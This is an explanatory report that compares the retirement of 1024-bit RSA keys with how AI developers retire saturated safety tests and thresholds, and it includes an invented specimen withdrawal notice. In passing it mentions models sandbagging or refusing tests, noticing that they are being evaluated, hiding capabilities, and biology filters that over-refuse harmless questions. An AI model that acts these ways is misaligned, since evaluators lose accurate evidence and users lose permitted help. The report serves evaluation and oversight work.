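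Removing the 1024-bit roots caused trouble for people who thought they had already upgraded. DigiCert's *News 09-12-2014* (2014) relays a report that more than 100,000 websites depended on the first eight roots, although many of their certificates had probably expired. Red Hat's *Compatibility changes related to CA certificates with 1024-bit RSA keys* explains that most certificates from the affected authorities already used stronger keys. But many servers still pointed browsers to the old root.

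Browsers could often find another route to a newer root, but a lot of other software could not. In *RSA1024 cacert cleanups* (2014), Daniel Stenberg, who develops the file-transfer program curl, reported that two widely used security libraries, OpenSSL and GnuTLS, did not search for alternative routes, at least when they used the list of roots that curl takes from Mozilla, and he expected "partial breakage and tears".

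Microsoft began with an update that made Windows reject RSA keys shorter than 1024 bits but still accept 1024-bit keys (Microsoft, 2012). Administrators could install it from August 2012 and record which certificates it blocked, and in October Microsoft began sending it to everyone automatically. Microsoft said that keys below 1024 bits "can be successfully guessed in a short amount of time". This was true of 512-bit keys but exaggerated for the longest keys the update blocked, since nobody published the factors of RSA-896 until 2026.

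Microsoft kept that minimum for twelve years. Patterson (2024), in *TLS server authentication*, announced that in the last quarter of 2024 Windows would stop accepting website certificates with keys shorter than 2048 bits if they led back to a public root that Microsoft trusts. Microsoft cited advances in computing power and cryptanalysis, and offered administrators a setting as a temporary workaround. The Forum's rules had by then banned such certificates for more than ten years, so the new minimum was mainly a backstop.

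### Where 1024-bit keys remained

McPherrin (2026) writes in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that "the world uses RSA of at least 2048 bits". That is a fair description of public websites in 2026, but 1024-bit keys remain in places that browser makers do not control.

An email server can sign outgoing messages and publish its public key in the domain name system, the internet's address book, so that receivers can check where a message came from. RFC 8301, the 2018 standard for these keys, recommends at least 2048 bits but permits 1024, and requires receivers to accept both. People stayed with the shorter key partly because it is easier to publish. The domain name system stores text in pieces of up to 255 characters. A 1024-bit public key takes about 216 characters and fits in one piece, while a 2048-bit key takes about 392 and has to be split, which some administrators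 get wrong.

No single company can end the use of short keys in email by refusing them. A mail provider that rejects short keys may lose genuine messages that its customers wanted, whereas a browser maker that rejects a certificate inconveniences the website, whose owner can replace the certificate.

DNSSEC, which signs domain name records, has a better argument for shorter keys. In the *2048-bit RSA keys* thread, Paul Wouters pointed out that recommendations for longer keys assumed secrets that had to last for decades, whereas a DNSSEC operator can replace a key in hours or days. An attacker who needs ten months to factor a key gains little if the operator stopped using it nine months ago. But this argument only holds for operators who replace their keys regularly, and they have to replace them more often as attacks get faster.

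Old hardware accounts for some of the rest. TechRadar's *1024-bit RSA keys for Windows will soon be no more* warned that older network storage devices would have trouble with the 2024 change. If the manufacturer no longer provides updates, the owner has to replace the device or keep the weak key. Microsoft's rule did not apply to companies that run private certificate authorities for their own staff. The researchers who forged a signature in September 2026 used a hardware module that could still sign with a 1024-bit key.

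NIST's legacy-use status also deliberately allows people to keep verifying old signatures, because a court may need to check a contract signed in 2009. Barker and Roginsky advise keeping such documents in secure storage, or adding a timestamp and a second, stronger signature before anyone can forge the first. They have no comparable remedy for encrypted messages that an eavesdropper recorded. If the eavesdropper may be able to find the key, the owner should assume that the message is no longer secret.

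### What helped and what slipped

Users of 1024-bit keys had a ready replacement. Most software could already handle 2048-bit RSA keys in 2010, and the longer key used the same algorithm, so many administrators only had to choose a different number when they next renewed a certificate. GlobalSign's request for 1536 bits is a small example of how this weakened objections, since the supposed obstacle was gone within days once engineers tested it. Without a ready replacement, Mozilla would have found it much harder to distinguish customers who could not switch from those who had not tried.

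Public deadlines gave people time to plan, and a limit on expiry dates let certificates expire on schedule, so very few owners had to replace a working certificate early. NIST also treated new signatures separately from old ones, which meant it didn't have to choose between allowing weak signatures forever and making every archived document unverifiable.

The deprecated status was less satisfactory because it leaves the decision to the user, who is supposed to accept the risk. That works for a company signing its own records, but a website's owner chooses the key while visitors bear much of the risk of impersonation. Mozilla wrote in 2010 that people relying on a 1024-bit certificate should also decide whether to accept the risk, but hardly anyone checks the length of an online shop's key before entering a card number.

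Software solved this by refusing old keys instead of leaving the choice to the visitor. McPherrin's experiment shows how effective refusal can be. In 1999 the Netscape browser included two 512-bit roots from a Canadian certificate authority, and researchers factored RSA-155, a modulus of the same length, a few months later. Netscape removed the roots in 2002. In 2026 McPherrin factored one of them in 32 hours on a desktop computer and used it to set up a website with a valid-looking certificate. The only browser that would accept the certificate was a copy of the 1999 version with its clock set back to before October 2003, so the broken key puts nobody in danger.

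Most of the dates slipped, although not for the same reasons.

| Step | Date first announced | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: no new 1024-bit signatures | End of 2010 | Moved to the end of 2013 |
| Mozilla: authorities stop issuing 1024-bit certificates | End of 2010 | Exceptions allowed if the certificate expired by the end of 2013 |
| Mozilla: remove 1024-bit roots | End of 2013 | In stages from September 2014 |

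NIST's delay was defensible because it had new evidence about factoring and published its reasoning. But NIST issued the final version in January 2011, just after the original deadline, so organisations that had to decide in 2010 could rely only on a draft. Mozilla's nine-month delay had more to do with the work of removing roots without cutting off websites. The delay did no known harm, but it would have left users exposed if an attacker had been closer to factoring a root key than the academics were.

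Allowing old keys where replacement is expensive also gives the most time to the systems that are hardest to fix, and after the deadline nobody has much reason to fix them. Giving each exception an end date helps. Mozilla's exceptions for new certificates ended in 2013, but the Forum's permission for old roots had no end date and lasted until browser makers removed those roots.

### The planned withdrawal of RSA-2048

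The 2048-bit keys that replaced 1024-bit ones are now also due to be withdrawn. NIST (2026) announced the final timetable on 27 October. NIST will deprecate RSA after 2030 and, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), disallow it after 2035. RSA will therefore be deprecated for five years, compared with three for 1024-bit keys.

RSA Laboratories in 2003 and NIST in 2007 both treated 2030 as the end date for 2048-bit keys, based on how fast they expected factoring to improve on ordinary computers. NIST's new timetable keeps 2030 but is a response to quantum computers, which could also break much longer RSA keys.

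An earlier draft of the timetable would have deprecated only keys with about 112 bits of strength after 2030, which includes RSA-2048 but not longer keys. Ivezic reports that the final version covers every approved size, so people who had planned to move to 3072 bits would no longer delay deprecation by doing so. Moody and colleagues direct users to post-quantum standards instead.

Those standards are available, but switching to them is a bigger change than lengthening an RSA key. A signature from ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for RSA-2048. Its smallest public key would take up about 1,750 characters in the Domain Name System (DNS), where email servers look up keys. The 392 characters of an RSA-2048 key already put some administrators off. The larger sizes may also be a problem for devices with little memory. The number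 of systems that don't switch could easily be larger this time.

US agencies have to move their most important systems by 2030 and 2031, well before the final cut-off. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) describes guidance on how to put the most sensitive systems first. National security systems follow separate NSA rules, CNSA 2.0, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. In its warning of 2 December, the NSA also urged operators of these systems to make it easy to switch algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

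NIST's October dates stand until it publishes new ones, but it is planning a faster timetable and may soon replace them. In 2011, slower progress than expected let NIST postpone the end of 1024-bit keys. This time the evidence is leading NIST toward an earlier deadline, and users of RSA-2048 may have less time than the published dates suggest.

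## Withdrawing and replacing an AI safety test or threshold

NIST withdrew 1024-bit keys by publishing a table of statuses and dates that applied to every federal agency. AI developers have no common table, and announce changes to their safety tests and thresholds in blog posts, revisions of their own policies and system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. Readers often have to work out which safety claim is no longer supported.

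### How OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark where maintainers often rejected solutions that passed, was partly a safety test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links it to the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy, so a low score was some evidence that the model had not reached that level.

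OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty grading and contamination, meaning models had seen the problems or answers in training.

The benchmark has 500 problems taken from real bug reports, and a model solves one if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one, the hidden tests require a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentions. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check for fixes to three.

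That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, so the leading models may have had almost no room left to improve.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details for some of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this from only a problem's identification code. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning referred to a change in a later release of the software.

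Faulty tests lower scores, and contamination raises them. Faulty tests are the greater worry for a rule-out claim, because they make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI was mainly concerned with whether the scores still measured progress. It did not name any safety claim that had depended on them, or say what supports any such claim now.

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro until it had new benchmarks of its own. The same questioning turned up fewer and milder signs of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists the old benchmark, using the 484 problems that work on Epoch's systems, but labels it "Flawed". That seems a good compromise, since people can still compare older models and the label warns them about the newer ones.

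### How long tests last

SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months and Cybench about two years, while models solved Zero Energy at the first attempt. These well-known cases may not be typical, so the study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues is a better guide. They found that benchmarks with private test data resisted saturation no better than public ones, but that expert-written benchmarks resisted it better than crowdsourced ones.

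The finding about private data matters for OpenAI's plan to write more benchmarks privately. Secrecy is useful because it stops a model from memorising the answers, but the next model can still be better at the task.

Zero Energy took five months to build. If a test lasts 18 months and its successor takes as long to build, work on the successor has to start about 13 months after the first test appears, and probably sooner for cyber security tests.

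### Persuasion and the revised thresholds

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for users, its guidelines for how models behave and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the removal was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

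Removing a category loosens its threshold completely, because no result can then trigger the safeguards attached to it. The measures OpenAI adopted instead may be useful, but they work mostly after release and don't replace a decision before release about whether a model is too persuasive. Anthropic still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, although its test of influence campaigns appears saturated.

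Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy loosened what happens when a model reaches a threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out nine complaints about the company from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, along with the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. One complaint is that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

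Other developers have made similar changes. According to Forkast, an expert panel grading AI companies found that industry leaders had weakened or cancelled commitments to pause near a red line. Panel members called this "moving goalposts".

Amodei's defence is stronger for some revisions than for others. Anthropic had good reason to drop its 6× safety buffer, because its tests could not measure the buffer reliably. Better measurement may also change when a commitment to stop applies, but it does not explain why a company should no longer be bound by that commitment. The best argument for removing the commitment is that stopping alone achieves little if competitors carry on, but this does not show that the model is less dangerous.

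Anthropic loosened its automated R&D threshold in July 2026. In November it declared the threshold reached, a day after the system card for Mythos 5.2 had placed that model below it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the system card's conclusion. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, while the policy sets the threshold at a doubling of overall progress. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but METR's estimate does not justify ruling out a doubling.

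### What can replace a saturated test

A harder test is the usual replacement because it fits into the existing procedure and developers can run it on every new model. But the supply of harder tests is limited. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, asks agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. According to METR (2026), agents can already complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Such tasks take much longer to saturate, but somebody has to judge the results.

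Controlled trials with people measure how much a model helps someone, which is what many thresholds are about. They have no fixed ceiling of difficulty, because they compare people who have the model with people who lack it. Their weakness is that they are slow, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

Expert judgement is faster, and developers turn to it when their automated tests are no longer informative. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, so those tests no longer helped to rule out the danger. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

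Those staff had used the model in real work, so they could notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers. But they were only 16 people, all employed by the company whose model they were judging, and a question about the next three months is partly a forecast. Anthropic also argued more broadly that month that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

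Outside review can expose a weak argument, as it did there, but a reviewer who sees only the company's own evidence can't make up for a missing measurement. Reviews are more useful when the reviewers also collect evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies were using internally. METR has also argued for reviewing companies at regular intervals instead of only when they release a model, which makes sense if staff use new models for months before customers can.

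These methods work best together. A developer could run a harder test on every model, ask experts to examine surprising results, and keep the slow trials for models that seem to have made a real advance. Outsiders can then check the developer's conclusion. These steps don't guarantee an answer, as Anthropic's recent work on biology shows.

### Would Anthropic's biology tests catch a sudden advance?

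Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, CB-2, concerns novel biological and chemical weapons. The company tested whether Mythos 5.2 had reached it by having teams use the model for up to 16 hours on difficult technical problems. The problems involved either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare-earth elements. Graders then scored the teams' reports.

The results, which Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, were mixed. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos. But no team using any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos also cited papers with little bearing on the problem and overestimated how original its ideas were.

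Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, thinking it unlikely that such a modest improvement had taken the model over the threshold, but questioned the method. Mowshowitz wanted to know what score would have triggered the threshold and was "not convinced" that these tests would catch a step change in advance. Mowshowitz also thought someone would eventually find a way around the faults that hold the models back.

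This test is far from saturated at a feasibility score of 3, but nobody knows how the score relates to the danger. If poor judgement is the main thing keeping the score low, one improvement might raise it to 8, even without a new model. A team could add a second model to check the first one's ideas, or have an experienced scientist reject the bad ones. Participants also reported operational problems that may have come from the software around the model, which somebody could fix after release.

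Anthropic could make the test more informative by fixing a trigger score before the next round, letting some teams build their own tools, and repeating the exercise on a model it has already released. If the score rises on that unchanged model, the company will learn that later improvements by users can take a model across the threshold. The test still cannot rule out that someone will find a better method next month, because it covers only today's methods.

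Safeguards matter more when a test leaves this much doubt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company sells one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cyber security, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A company that does this depends less on getting the CB-2 decision exactly right.

Safeguards can also be too strict, and a developer can correct that without changing the threshold. Fable 5 used to switch to a weaker model when users asked about biology, often for harmless questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic justified the update on the grounds that the filter was catching the wrong questions. It would have needed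 different evidence to claim that biological weapons had become less of a concern.

### METR's reviews of the August risk report

Misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is even harder to rule out with a test. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the Mythos 5 system card, changing "low" alignment risk to "very low" in the summary to match the rest of the document. Two months later, in its risk report covering the same model, Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

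METR reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

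So the reassurance depends on what the models cannot yet do, and it will weaken as they improve. Anthropic lists some of the same doubts among the limitations of its argument. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and models might notice more often than the company thinks that they are being tested. Any of these would make a good test result less reassuring.

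The terms of the review also matter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Examples in it that were missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

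METR saw far more internal data when it reviewed the automated R&D section in November, but Anthropic's redactions kept most of the best evidence from being published. METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than undisclosed redaction, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence they can't see.

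In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. Companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could contribute, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were.

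The main difficulty is commercial secrecy, and Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. When METR and Anthropic disagree about evidence that only they have seen, a reader can still use their published conclusions. If neither can confidently rule out the danger, the sensible conclusion is that it remains possible, even if both think it unlikely. The developer should plan its safeguards on that basis and say when it will reassess the danger.

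### A specimen withdrawal notice

The notice below is invented, including the company, models, tests and results. It shows how a developer might retire a saturated cyber test while keeping track of the claim that depended on it. The statuses come from NIST.

| Part | Invented notice from "Company X", 18 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Test | Range A, a simulated small-company network with no defenders |
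| Claim no longer supported | "Model M cannot take over a small company's network without human help." Claims 2 and 5 of our last risk report relied on this test. |
| Evidence | Model M finished Range A in 20 of 20 runs. Model L, its predecessor, finished none of 20. We checked the records of all 40 runs and found no leaked answers or grading errors. |
| Status for Model M and stronger models | Disallowed as evidence of safety from today |
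| Status for Model L and weaker models | Deprecated. A failing score counts until 30 April 2027, but only if we repeat the test with current tools. |
| Threshold | We are treating the cyber threshold as reached for Model M from today. |
| Interim safeguards | Only security teams that we have vetted can use Model M's full cyber abilities. Filters block high-risk requests from everyone else. |
| Replacement | Range B, with active defenders and no planted weakness. Our head of evaluations is responsible for delivering it by 30 June 2027. An outside evaluator will also run it. |
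| If the replacement is late | The safeguards stay in place. |
| Conditions for reversal | We will reconsider the safeguards if Model M fails all 300 runs on Range B and the outside evaluator agrees that the test was sound. We will reinstate Range A only if we find that these results were wrong. |
| Continued use | We will run Range A on every new model to detect regressions, and will not cite a pass or a fail as evidence of safety. |

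The notice gives two statuses because a test that is useless for Model M, which always passes it, may still show that Model L lacks the ability. Key lengths are different, because once an attacker can factor 1024-bit moduli, every key of that length is weak. Model L has to be retested with current tools because somebody may have found a better way to use the model since the original test.

The figure of 300 comes from the chance that a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail 300 independent runs in a row, which is 0.99^300, or about 5%. That many failures without a success is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. Twenty straight failures would leave open a rate as high as 14%, which is too high if an attacker can try again. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Failed runs could cost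 more if the model keeps working until its budget runs out.

Even that result would apply only to the conditions of Range B, including its budget and the tools the model had. The outside evaluator would have to judge whether those conditions were close enough to a real attack to justify removing the safeguards.

### Why the old test is still worth running

Range A can no longer show that a strong model is safe, but it can still show that something has gone wrong. Suppose Model N, the successor to Model M, finishes Range A in only 12 of 20 runs. Training may have damaged an ability, the testing software may be faulty, or the model may be refusing the task or deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). In any of these cases, evaluators would have reason to doubt a low score on Range B too.

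The old test is also useful for checking safeguards. On the public version of a model, the filters should stop most attempts to complete a cyber test. If the public version suddenly starts passing Range A, the filters have probably stopped working, even though the model's underlying ability may not have changed. Developers can run this check with little effort after every update.

Keeping a retired test carries some risk because its results remain easy to quote. Listing them under a separate heading for regression tests would help, as would a note beside each score that it no longer supports a rule-out claim.

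### Signs of a bad withdrawal

| Failure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Silent dropping | A test in one system card is missing from the next, with no explanation. |
| Redefinition just after a threshold is reached | The wording changes soon after a model comes close to the threshold, without new evidence that the danger is smaller. |
| No replacement | The company drops the test but keeps the claim, and gives no date for new evidence. |
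| A retired test still cited as reassurance | A summary or risk report uses a score that the company has elsewhere called uninformative. |

None of these signs proves bad faith. A developer may drop an expensive test because a cheaper one gives the same result, and a new definition may correct a mistake. The developer should be able to explain such a change in a few sentences, and the lack of an explanation is often the most worrying sign.

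OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified openly. It published its audit, gave a date and recommended a replacement. The announcement would have been more useful for safety if OpenAI had also listed the risk assessments that used the benchmark and said whether their conclusions still held.

Anthropic's July change to the automated R&D threshold is a harder case. METR thinks it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, so the timing fits the second row of the table. But the August risk report lists the change near the beginning, where readers can find it, and Anthropic declared even the looser threshold reached four months later, so if the change was meant to avoid reaching the threshold, it did not work for long.

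A developer could remove much of this suspicion by reporting results under both the old and new definitions in the first risk report after a change. If a model is below the threshold under both, the new wording made no difference to the decision. If it is above the old threshold and below the new one, the developer should have to explain why the lower level of protection is enough.
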